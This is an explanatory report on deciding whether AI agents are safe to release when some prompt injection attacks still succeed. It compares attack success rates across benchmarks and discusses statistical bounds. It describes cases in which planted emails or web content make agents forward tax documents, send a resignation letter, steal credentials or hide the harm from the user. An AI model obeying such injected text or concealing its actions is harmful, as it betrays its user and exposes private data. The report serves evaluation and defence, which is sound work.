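# Deciding whether an AI agent is safe enough to release when some attacks still succeed

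## What does it mean for an attack on an AI agent to succeed?

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through tools, such as sending email, browsing the web or running code. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent receives a goal, splits it into steps, carries out a step, checks the result and continues until it finishes or reaches a stopping condition. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) includes roughly this loop in its definition and adds that humans check in much less often than the agent acts. This is much of what makes agents useful, but it also makes their mistakes more harmful. A reader can usually check and correct a chatbot's false statement, but the same error in an agent with access to a bank account may lead to a payment that is hard to reverse.

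Companies that build AI agents test them with attacks before release, and in nearly every case some attacks succeed. Whether the agent can be released anyway depends partly on what counts as a successful attack, which varies a lot from test to test.

Suppose an email assistant can read its user's mailbox and send messages in her name. Each morning she asks it to summarise her new mail, and occasionally to reply to a message. The mailbox holds her tax returns, a scan of her passport and some frank messages from colleagues. Anyone who knows her address can get text to the assistant by emailing her, and the assistant can send what it has read to anyone.

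### Attacks by a stranger and attacks by the user

Suppose a user asks her AI assistant for a morning summary of her email. One email, from a stranger, contains instructions meant for the assistant, which follows them and forwards her tax documents to the stranger. This is a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in content an agent reads to make it serve the attacker instead of its user. The tax documents come from a hypothetical case in OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). The same post describes an attack that OpenAI produced while testing Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent. The user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent read a planted email and, following its instructions, sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.

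In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. For example, she wants the assistant to write fraudulent messages and send them to a few hundred pensioners, who are the victims. The model's safeguards should prevent this, but she finds a way to prompt the assistant into doing it anyway.

Willison (2024) complained in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* that people mix the two terms up. Part of the reason is that the terms classify attacks by different criteria. *SoK* (2026), a survey of injection attacks, defines a jailbreak by its goal and target (getting past the model's safety training) and an injection by its mechanism (untrusted text overriding someone's instructions). Many researchers also use "direct" prompt injection for cases where a user overrides the instructions of the company running the application, for instance to make a support bot reveal its confidential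 setup. They call the stranger's email "indirect" prompt injection, which is usually what "prompt injection" alone means in discussions of agents.

In a jailbreak, a user requests something the model should not do for anyone, while an attacker using an injection often requests something innocent, like forwarding a document, that the assistant should do if its user asked. Training a model to refuse harmful requests therefore does little against injections. An attacker could also combine the two by sending an email with injected instructions to send fraudulent messages.

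For a decision about release, three practical differences matter.

A jailbreaker and a stranger who attacks by email differ first in how they can retry. The jailbreaker sees each refusal and can reword the request at once. The stranger usually sees nothing until the attack works, but he can send his email to ten thousand people or test the attack on his own account with the same product. Retries help because a model's output varies from run to run. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reports that the average success rate of five attacks rose from 57% to 80% when it ran each one 25 times instead of once. The model it tested dates from October 2024, so the percentages are out of date, but an attacker who can retry easily still has this advantage.

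The jailbreaker is also easier for the provider to stop than the stranger is. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes the jailbreaker as an authenticated user, so the provider can slow down, suspend or report his account. The stranger needs no account to send an email, and if the provider blocks his address, he can get another. The provider can act against the account he uses to rehearse the attack, but only if it notices that account.

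Finally, injections and jailbreaks harm different people. An injection harms a customer who used the product as intended, along with anyone whose private messages are in her mailbox. She and the provider want the same thing, so the provider can warn her or have the assistant ask her before it sends anything. These measures don't help against a jailbreak, because the jailbreaker will click "confirm". The pensioners never agreed to any terms of use and never saw a warning. *Beware EviLLM* (2026) notes that the victim of a jailbreak is sometimes hard even to name, for example when the model has only explained how to commit a crime.

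### What tests count as success

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks in a test that achieve the attacker's goal. This rate depends heavily on which attacks the testers use and when they stop testing, as well as on the agent itself.

The main distinction between attacks is whether they come from a fixed list or from an adaptive attacker, a person or program that changes the attack in response to how the system behaves. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes an adaptive test on an assistant almost identical to the one above. An automated attacker repeatedly rewrites a malicious email, using the assistant's responses as a guide, until the assistant reveals private details such as a passport number. Adapting the attack made a large difference in CAISI's experiment. Against the same agent, the strongest attack already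 in circulation worked 11% of the time, and the strongest one that CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed for that particular model worked 81% of the time.

Testers also choose whether to attack the model alone or together with its safeguards, which are added protections such as a classifier that screens incoming email or blocks suspicious outgoing messages. Developers increasingly combine several safeguards, a strategy the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence in depth. The attack success rate for the model alone is a poor guide to the rate for a product with safeguards, and vice versa.

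When to count the attack as successful is a subtler question. For the stranger's email to cause the loss of the tax documents, the assistant has to read it, the safeguards have to miss it, the model has to follow its instructions, and the assistant has to send the documents to the attacker's address. The model is hijacked once it starts to follow the attacker, but the harm is not complete until the assistant sends the documents.

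Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, recorded every one of these steps. They ran a public contest against a simulated email assistant, in which participants tried to make it send a particular message to a particular address. The first phase drew about 371,000 submissions. The organisers recorded what the assistant did even with emails that a safeguard had flagged, so their counts allow the success rate to be worked out in more than one way:

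| What counts as success | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant used its send function, flagged email or not | about 41,200 | 11% |
| It sent the right content to the right address, flagged email or not | about 24,400 | 6.6% |
| It sent the right content to the right address, and no safeguard flagged the email | about 3,000 | 0.8% |

All three rows describe the same assistant and the same attacks, yet the top figure is almost fourteen times the bottom one. The contest used two small models that are long out of date, so none of these is a current rate. Attackers also faced a tradeoff, because the emails that worked best on the model were easier to spot. Nearly 19% of the emails that the safeguards flagged got the assistant to send something, compared with about 4% of those they missed.

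Users are harmed only when an attack reaches the last row, but developers should care about the earlier rows too, because an attack can fall short for reasons that have nothing to do with security. *WASP*, a test of web agents that Evtimov and colleagues published in 2025, found that attacks partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but the agents often failed to finish what the attacker wanted. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) puts the completed attacks at no more than 17%. *WASP* calls this failure to finish "security by incompetence". *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) adds that the test's legitimate tasks take a step or two while some of the attacker's tasks take many, so an agent may appear to resist only because the attacker's task is too long for it. This sort of protection disappears as agents become more capable, so a gap between hijacking and harm is much less reassuring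 when it comes from the agent's incompetence than when a safeguard caused it.

Some testers therefore count an attack as successful even if the attacker doesn't get what he wanted. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), for example, counts any attack that diverts the agent from the user's task. CAISI counts an attack only if the agent completes the malicious task, though it confusingly calls that outcome a hijack.

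Other tests count an attack as successful only if the agent also hides the harm. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a contest that set this condition for most scenarios, requiring the agent to conceal the harm from the user in its final reply. In one scenario, the assistant marks an email about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary, so the user misses the deadline. The condition is sensible because users tend to look only at the final reply, and an agent that mentions what it did gives them a chance to repair the harm. That chance helps a lot with a missed deadline but very little once a stranger has a scan of the user's passport. A test that excludes cases like the passport scan because the agent disclosed them will understate the danger.

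No version of the rate measures how severe a successful attack is. CAISI's five attacks ranged from sending a harmless email to an untrusted address up to copying the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom, but each counted equally towards the average.

### Why some attacks keep working

Before the assistant writes its summary, the software around it joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of her emails. The model receives the result as one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts what comes next.

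Prompt injection resembles an older software problem, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers solved that problem with parameterised queries, which fix in advance what is command and what is data, so that the database never runs the data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, warns against expecting the same cure for language models. It argues that databases are designed to treat instructions and data differently, while a language model only predicts the next token and doesn't distinguish between the two.

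Developers label the parts of a model's input by source and train the model to give the user's words more weight than the contents of an email. This helps, but the training only makes the model tend to respect the labels; nothing forces it to. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how models internally represent the source of a piece of text, and found that this depends mostly on how the text sounds, even when the label contradicts it. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, 2% succeeded where the model's confusion about the source was lowest, and 70% where it was highest.

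Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, think that perfectly separating instructions from data would not solve the problem of prompt injection. Their example is an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The approval is a claim of fact, and the assistant needs to know whether it is true. An assistant that ignores all such claims will also ignore genuine approvals.

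Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian turn this into a small proof. Suppose an approval is real in one situation and made up by an attacker in another, and nothing the assistant can check tells the two apart. The assistant must then act with the same probability, *p*, in both. It carries out the attack with probability *p* and wrongly ignores the real approval with probability 1 − *p*, so lowering one raises the other. The assumption that the two situations are indistinguishable often fails when an assistant can ask its user or verify a sender cryptographically, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their theorem does not establish that an indistinguishable pair always exists. They expect such pairs to become more common as agents work with less supervision, which seems plausible but is a forecast.

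Two public statements in December 2025 reached similar conclusions about prompt injection. On 8 December, David C wrote that such attacks "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. On 22 December, OpenAI, which sells an AI agent and has good reason to want the problem solved, wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams and social engineering on the web.

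Defences have improved since. Anthropic's model Opus 5 resisted every attack across 129 browser scenarios in the company's own tests, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. This is consistent with the December statements, which concern attacks in general, including those nobody has tried yet. In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier says that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

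### The decision

Residual risk is the risk that remains after all the protections are in place. David C applies the term to prompt injection and tells organisations to manage the risk through design and operation, because no product they can buy will remove it. A developer whose agent is still vulnerable to some attacks therefore has three options.

The developer can release the agent as it is and accept the remaining risk, release it with limits, or hold it back. With limits, the email assistant might draft messages but never send them, or ask its user before sending each one. OpenAI already has Atlas ask for confirmation before it sends an email or completes a purchase. David C also allows for holding an agent back, since a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. Some security researchers would say the same of products already on sale.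 Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, quotes one of them, Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security, who thought it reasonable to doubt that browser agents were yet worth the risk for everyday users.

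## How often do attacks still succeed against current agents?

Most prompt injections now fail against the most resistant models, but measured success rates vary widely between tests. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that a single attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded about once in 500 attempts. In September, it published results from a coding test with a stronger attacker, in which nine in ten attempts against the same model succeeded. A developer deciding whether to release an agent could cite either number, so it matters how each test works.

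### The Gray Swan benchmark

The security firm Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to hijack AI agents. In one contest, which Dziemian and colleagues described in March 2026, participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios and found more than 8,000 successful attacks. Every model was vulnerable to some of these attacks, including models whose developers had added defences.

Contests are good for finding attacks, but they don't compare models reliably because nothing makes participants try equally hard against each one. Gray Swan built the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark to compare models, working with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several model developers, including Anthropic. Contestants attacked models in 28 new scenarios that covered coding, using software tools and controlling a computer through its screen. In each scenario, the attacker tries to cause something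 irreversible, such as a leak of private data or a payment. The builders removed duplicates and kept 1,130 attacks that worked on several models.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the technical report published with the model, gives the July results. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5, 0.5% against its predecessor Opus 4.8, and 3.1% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 2.0%, 5.5% and 20.0% of the time, respectively. One attempt against Sol was more likely to succeed than 15 against Opus 5. The most resistant model from any other company was Meta's Muse Spark, at 16.5% within 15 attempts.

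Anthropic helped select the attacks and ran this comparison, in which its own model ranked first. It tested Claude models without additional safeguards and rival models through their public endpoints, which may include safeguards. That difference should, if anything, have helped the rivals.

The origin of the attacks could distort the comparison more. Contestants often tailor an attack to a specific model, so a model they attacked in the contest tends to look worse on the benchmark than one they didn't. Anthropic warned in July that the result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was not comparable for this reason. By September it reported results only for models that the contestants had not targeted.

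The September results, in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, come from a larger version of the benchmark with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. This time Gray Swan selected the attacks and ran the test. Single attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time, and attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. Attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 9.2% of the time against the best model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others. The 0.1% figure comes from five successes in 7,124 runs, so a few more or fewer would change it a lot.

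Opus 5 did worse than in July. Its attack success rate within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8%, and its rate for single attempts doubled to 0.4%. The test now included new scenarios and attacks, and Gray Swan now ran Claude models with their blocking classifiers on. These classifiers look for risky requests about cybersecurity and biology, and when they block one, an older model answers instead. This fallback made no visible difference to Fable 5.1, which had one successful attack in 1,653 runs with the older model and four in 5,471 without it. The new attacks are therefore the more likely reason for Opus 5's higher rate, although Anthropic gives no such breakdown for Opus 5.

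The number of attacks in a benchmark is also a poor guide to their variety. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm ran two automated attack tools against the same small model. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other found 4,282. The researchers then retrained a copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three attacks that were not used in the retraining. At worst, attacks succeeded in 19 of 40 tasks against the copy trained on the larger collection and in 11 against the copy trained on the smaller one.

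The researchers think that once a tool finds a trick that works, it keeps reusing it in new words. Their test was small, and they chose its 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them, but the same pattern appeared in three of their four set-ups. Gray Swan's attacks come from many people, so they should be more varied. However, Anthropic doesn't say whether removing duplicates meant removing attacks with the same wording or the same technique.

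### Attacks through a web browser

An agent that browses the web reads pages that anyone can write. Anthropic tests browsing separately, using attacks by red teamers, professionals who attack systems to find their weaknesses. The July version had 129 environments, which Anthropic chose so that the agent would always encounter the attack. The attacker made ten attempts in each environment, and a program checked whether each one succeeded.

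The table below gives two rates for the browser test. The attempt-level rate is the share of all attempts that succeed, and the scenario-level rate is the share of test situations in which at least one attempt succeeds. All the models reasoned before acting, which Anthropic calls "thinking". Anthropic turned off its safeguards to test the models on their own, but customers always get the product with safeguards on.

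| Model, July 2026 | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | Browser test, attempt-level | Browser test, scenario-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 29.7% | 71 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 31.5% | 81 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.93% | 9 of 129 |

Each of the four models ranks differently in the browser test than on the Gray Swan benchmark. Mythos 5 was almost as resistant as Opus 5 on the benchmark, yet nearly a third of the browser attacks on it succeeded. Sonnet 5 was the least resistant of the four on the benchmark but the most resistant in the browser test. All four models come from one developer, and a buyer who chose among them by the Gray Swan figures alone could easily pick the wrong one for browsing.

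In the browser columns, Opus 5 looks four times as vulnerable as Sonnet 5 when measured by attempts, but attacks succeeded in a similar number of scenarios, 11 for Opus 5 and 9 for Sonnet 5. The percentages imply about 48 successful attempts against Opus 5 and 12 against Sonnet 5, so an attack that worked on Opus 5 usually worked again when the attacker repeated it, while most of those that worked on Sonnet 5 did so only once.

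Anthropic called the July test adaptive, but according to its September card, the attacks in the current version came from testing against an older model, Opus 4.7, and were then applied to newer ones. Someone who tailored attacks to the newer models would presumably succeed more often. The test may also disadvantage models that resemble Opus 4.7. If the July attacks were produced the same way, this might explain part of Opus 4.8's poor result.

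The September version had 110 environments. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 0.28% of attempts on Sonnet 5, 2.09% on Opus 5, 2.64% on Fable 5.1 and 6.04% on its predecessor, Fable 5. With the full set of safeguards on, none succeeded against the first three. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios.

In about 16% of the attempts on Fable 5.1, an older model took over, and those attempts produced 21 of the 29 successful attacks, 20 of them against Opus 4.8. In the remaining attempts, which Fable 5.1 handled alone, attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time. A customer who buys the newest model therefore also gets some of the older model's weaknesses, because the safety classifier that triggers the fallback is designed to prevent a different danger.

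Anthropic has kept this arrangement in Fable 5.2, released in November. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Opus 4.8 still answers the cybersecurity requests that Fable 5.2 blocks. In early testing, Anthropic counted about 60% fewer such blocks than with Fable 5.1. If the same holds for sessions under attack, fewer of them will reach the weaker model.

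### Two tests from outside the developers

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models without a developer's involvement. The agents worked at a computer's command line on 40 long tasks, such as debugging a program or deploying a system. The researchers wrote 56 attacks, with goals that included stealing credentials, creating administrator accounts and corrupting data, and placed them in material the agent was likely to read during a task. This produced 26,220 attacked runs without defences. A second language model read the record of each run and judged whether the attack had influenced the agent's actions. Separately, a program looked for concrete traces, such as a stolen file.

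The attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average according to the language model judge, and 15.4% according to the program. The true rate may be higher than 19.6%, because the judge tended to miss successful attacks when Nguyen and colleagues compared it with human reviewers. Its agreement with the reviewers was only moderate, at 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A panel of three models agreed with the reviewers much more closely, at 0.92.

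Rates for individual models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%. The lowest, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, is misleading because the model's runs stopped early when they hit a spending limit. An agent that stops early has less time to do what the attacker wants, so it can seem safer than it is, like the incompetent agents in *WASP*. The program that looked for traces found a rate of 11.4% for the same model.

Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded 26.3% of the time, but the agent still completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs. It often treated the injected instructions as a legitimate part of the task and carried them out along with the rest, so a user who checked only whether the task was done would rarely have noticed anything wrong. Users could not rely on open refusals as a warning either, because no model refused in more than 1% of runs.

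Nguyen and colleagues also tested some of the models in different software, replaying 456 successful combinations of model, task and attack in two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. Only 102 succeeded again. Part of that drop would have happened in the original software too, because results vary between runs and the researchers replayed only attacks that had already succeeded. Even so, a model's attack success rate in one piece of software is weak evidence of its rate in another.

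None of the 19 models is a current flagship. For those, there are figures in PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from a security company. PromptArmor starts with realistic office work, for example analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and adds attacks modelled on ones its own researchers have discovered. The attackers' aims include data theft and ransomware. These are some of the results, each with its 95% confidence interval:

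| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 2.4% ± 2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 4.3% ± 2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 7.6% ± 3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 10.0% ± 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 10.0% ± 4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 33.3% ± 6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 50.0% ± 7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 91.4% ± 4.0 |

The intervals are too wide to reliably order adjacent models in the ranking, so GPT-6 Astra may or may not be more resistant than Fable 5.2. Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over both Claude models is larger than the uncertainty, at least on these tasks. In September, Anthropic wrote that all Claude models were substantially more robust than other frontier models, but given PromptArmor's evidence, that is no longer a safe assumption.

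PromptArmor advertises the benchmark as having the highest success rates against every provider's frontier models, so it has reason to favour attacks that work. This makes the benchmark useful for finding weaknesses, but its rates are a poor guide to how often an ordinary attack would succeed. PromptArmor also ran every model at medium effort, which limits how much the model reasons, and a customer may choose a different setting.

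### What the developers disclose

Anthropic's figures dominate the public record because it publishes so many. In early 2026, VentureBeat wrote that prompt injection had been a known risk for years but that nobody had quantified it. It was reporting on the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, in which Anthropic broke down attack success rates by setting, number of attempts and safeguards. The breakdown showed a weakness in graphical interfaces that an average would have hidden. A single attempt through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time, while none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment.

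Anthropic has since published similar breakdowns and corrections. In September it disclosed that Gray Swan had mislabelled some earlier runs, recording models as not thinking when they had been, and gave new figures.

OpenAI and Google have publicly described how they attack their own assistants, and OpenAI's account of the planted resignation letter is as concrete as anything in Anthropic's cards. These descriptions can show that a company takes the problem seriously, but customers can't use them to compare products. The rates above for GPT-5.6 Sol come from Anthropic and PromptArmor, and those for Gemini 4 and GPT-6 Astra come from PromptArmor alone. Both are awkward sources for such numbers, even when their work is careful, because Anthropic is a competitor and PromptArmor is a security vendor.

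Uneven disclosure also discourages developers from publishing their results. A developer that reports a 31.5% attack success rate for one of its own models invites criticism that it could have avoided by reporting nothing. The number of published failures is therefore not a reliable measure of how unsafe a product is.

Even Anthropic's figures can't be used to track progress over time, because its tests used different attackers. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a browser attack rate of 8.0% for Opus 4.5 without safeguards, using an automated attacker with 100 attempts per environment. The 31.5% for Opus 4.8 the following July came from attacks by professionals, so the two figures don't show that the newer model was four times as easy to hijack.

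Comparing results from different benchmarks can also make a developer's progress look greater than it is. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attackers with ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time against Opus 4.5 on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. On the September benchmark, the figure for Opus 5 was 3.6%. Some of that apparent improvement may be real, but nobody can say how much because the attacks were different.

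### Why the figures do not form one ranking

The problem is easiest to see with a single model. These are all results for Claude Opus 5:

| Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, July, one attempt | 0.2% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, September, one attempt | 0.4% |
| Browser test, September, all attempts | 2.09% |
| Browser test, July, all attempts | 3.70% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, September, within 15 attempts | 4.8% |
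| FrontierBreach | 10.0% |
| Coding test with Gray Swan's strongest automated attacker, all attempts | 90.93% |

Much of the spread in success rates comes from differences between the attackers. For the last row, Gray Swan trained its attacker on the same 40 scenarios it used in the test, an advantage that Anthropic says real attackers typically lack. The benchmark in the first two rows uses fixed attacks that work on many models and were not tailored to Opus 5. A real attacker's preparation might fall anywhere between these two.

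The tests also count different things. Gray Swan's scenarios are about irreversible harm, while the judge in *INFUSE* counts an attack as successful once it has influenced the agent's actions or decisions. A success rate within 15 attempts will usually be higher than a success rate per attempt, even for the same agent and attacks. Each test also runs the model inside different software, with different classifiers on or off.

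Attack success rates of 4% for one company's agent and 2% for another's do not show which is safer unless both come from the same test. Even then, the ranking may hold only for that kind of task. Anthropic and PromptArmor both found Opus 5 more resistant than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the gap was tenfold in one test and about threefold in the other. Meta's Muse Spark did slightly better than Sol in Anthropic's test, while its successor, Muse Spark 1.1, did slightly worse than Sol in PromptArmor's, though by less than the margin of error.

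Comparisons of successive models within one test are more reliable. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8, and Fable 5.1 on Fable 5, both on the Gray Swan benchmark and in the browser. We can reasonably conclude that these models became harder to hijack during 2026. The size of the improvement is much less certain, because the attack success rate for Opus 5 was about a third of Opus 4.8's on the benchmark but about an eighth in the browser.

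## What does a measured rate say about risk in real use?

An attack success rate measures how often particular testers succeeded when they attacked an agent a set number of times. A real attacker chooses his victims and may try once or ten thousand times. To judge the risk, a developer has to use the rate to estimate how likely such an attacker is to succeed.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose a stranger's email hijacks the assistant with probability *p*, and he sends *k* such emails. If the attempts are independent, so that one result has no bearing on the next, they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

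1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

An attack that works 0.5% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts, and a 99% chance in 1,000. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) derive the formula for repeated attempts at a single task and find that it fits records of real jailbreak attempts, as long as each harmful request is considered separately.

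Repeating a plain request can work about as well as using a jailbreak. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sent an old Llama 2 model 160 requests that another team had used to compare 17 jailbreak methods. They sent each request 50 times without a jailbreak, at a setting that makes the model's output unusually random. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 answers counted as a success. The best of the 17 methods had reached 88% on the same model, also with about 50 tries, and most of the others had scored below 60%. These figures aren't strictly comparable with the 83%, because the two teams judged success differently.

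### Uneven weaknesses

Applying the formula to a whole test assumes that *p* is the same in every scenario. Anthropic's July results for Opus 5 show how wrong that assumption can be. In the coding test, Gray Swan's automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, and 0.56% of the attempts succeeded. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, the attacker would have breached about 67% of the scenarios, or 27 of them, but it breached 13.

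The table shows the same comparison for three models, which all reasoned before acting and had no safeguards. The third column is calculated from the second using the formula.

| Model and test | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios breached, if *p* were the same everywhere | Scenarios actually breached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 67% | 13 of 40 (32.5%) |
| Sonnet 5, coding | 0.31% | 46% | 7 of 40 (17.5%) |
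| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | over 99.9% | 23 of 40 (57.5%) |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 66% | 1 of 14 (7%) |
| Sonnet 5, computer use | 2.25% | 99% | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| Opus 4.8, computer use | 7.14% | over 99.9% | 7 of 14 (50%) |

In every row, the share of scenarios breached is well below the prediction. Opus 4.8 is the most striking case, because in 17 of its 40 coding scenarios all 200 attempts failed, even though 7% of attempts succeeded overall. An agent is vulnerable in some situations and close to immune in others. For a given average success rate, the formula gives the highest share of scenarios that an attacker could expect to breach, and the real share falls as successes become more unevenly spread across scenarios.

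An average success rate can hide a much higher rate in one scenario. In the computer-use test, Opus 5 faced 2,800 attempts, of which about 15 succeeded, all in the same scenario. The success rate was therefore about 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other 13. The average of 0.54% implies about a 5% chance that at least one of ten attempts would succeed, but in the weak scenario the chance would be 54%.

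An attacker who knows which scenario is weak will choose it, so the average understates his chance of success. The average is a better estimate when attackers don't know which scenarios are weak. Clustering also helps the developer, because one weakness is easier to find and fix than 14 slight ones. But 14 scenarios is a small sample, and a breach in one of them is statistically compatible with a third of all such scenarios being vulnerable.

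CAISI's *Technical Blog* on agent hijacking describes a similar pattern in an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI used AgentDojo, a public test from ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel booking, Slack and banking, after fixing some bugs and adding more dangerous goals for the attacker, such as running a malicious program or copying all of a user's cloud files. In the experiment with five attacks described earlier, the average success rate reached 80% after 25 attempts, so the agent resisted all 25 in about a fifth of cases. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would have succeeded practically every time.

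The 57% average doesn't show how often each attack succeeded or how much damage it could do, but CAISI also looked at the five attacks one by one. The malicious program was among the worst, since the agent ran it often and an attacker who can run his own code on a victim's computer can do almost anything else. The agent rarely finished stealing the user's files, but CAISI argues that developers should still take that attack seriously because it would do so much damage.

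It is hard to predict from a short test what a persistent attacker would achieve, because some harmful requests succeed much more often than others. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to old Llama models 49 times each, and repeated this at different levels of randomness. The success rate of a single attempt stayed near 20% at all but the highest levels. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once rose with randomness, because more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none. So two systems with the same single-attempt rate can differ a lot in how many requests have succeeded after 50 attempts.

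Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, try to forecast the result of many attempts by modelling the unevenness. They assume that *p* varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. If a share *A* of requests has succeeded at least once after *n* attempts, their forecast for a larger number *N* is

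1 − (1 − A) × (n/N)^α

The number α comes from the test data and is small when many requests have almost no chance of success. For example, if 40% of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 52% with an α of 0.1 and 76% with an α of 0.4.

Using 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the attack success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 points for a simpler method. They also found that the ranking of attacks can reverse as attempts increase: one attack on GPT-4.1-mini was less successful than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. However, they tested the method only on jailbreaks, and it assumes that the attacker learns nothing from failed attempts. It also requires some successful attacks, and tests of the most resistant agents increasingly produce none.

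### What zero successes prove

In July's browser test, with Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of the 129 scenarios, but the risk could still be above zero. If attackers could breach a share *q* of all scenarios of this kind, a test of 129 scenarios would find no breach with probability (1 − *q*)^129. That probability is 5% when *q* is about 2.3%, and lower when *q* is higher, so statisticians call 2.3% the 95% upper bound. Dividing 3 by the number of scenarios gives almost the same answer.

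So the clean result is compatible with one vulnerable scenario in every 44. The attempts are clustered by scenario, and the ten in each scenario are not independent because they mostly probe the same weakness. Dividing 3 by all 1,290 attempts, which gives 0.23%, therefore does not produce a valid bound.

Ten attempts may also be too few to find a weakness. At a success rate of 7.5%, like that of the weak computer-use scenario, all ten attempts would fail 46% of the time. The bound of 2.3% therefore applies only to scenarios that this attacker could breach within ten attempts, and an attacker who made more attempts might breach others.

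The bound also applies only to scenarios like those in the test. The calculation treats the 129 scenarios as a random sample from a larger population, but Anthropic picked them by hand, and nobody has a list of all the pages that customers' agents will read. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers define in advance which attackers, goals and conditions a rate should represent. Without such a definition, a reader can't tell whether the browser result is relevant to an assistant that reads invoices, for example.

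Sometimes an agent passes a test because it never encountered the attack. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) ran an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model, through 20 scenarios and varied how late in the task the injection appeared. Attacks succeeded in 12 of the 20 scenarios when the injection was in the first tool's output, and in none when it was in the fifth tool's output. Rashidi gives a 95% interval of 0% to 16.1% for the second result, using a slightly more cautious method than the one above.

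Even that interval makes the agent look safer than the evidence supports. In 19 of the 20 runs, the agent finished the task before reaching the fifth tool, so it faced the injection only once, and resisted it. A longer task could have produced a very different result.

### Why a test may overstate the risk

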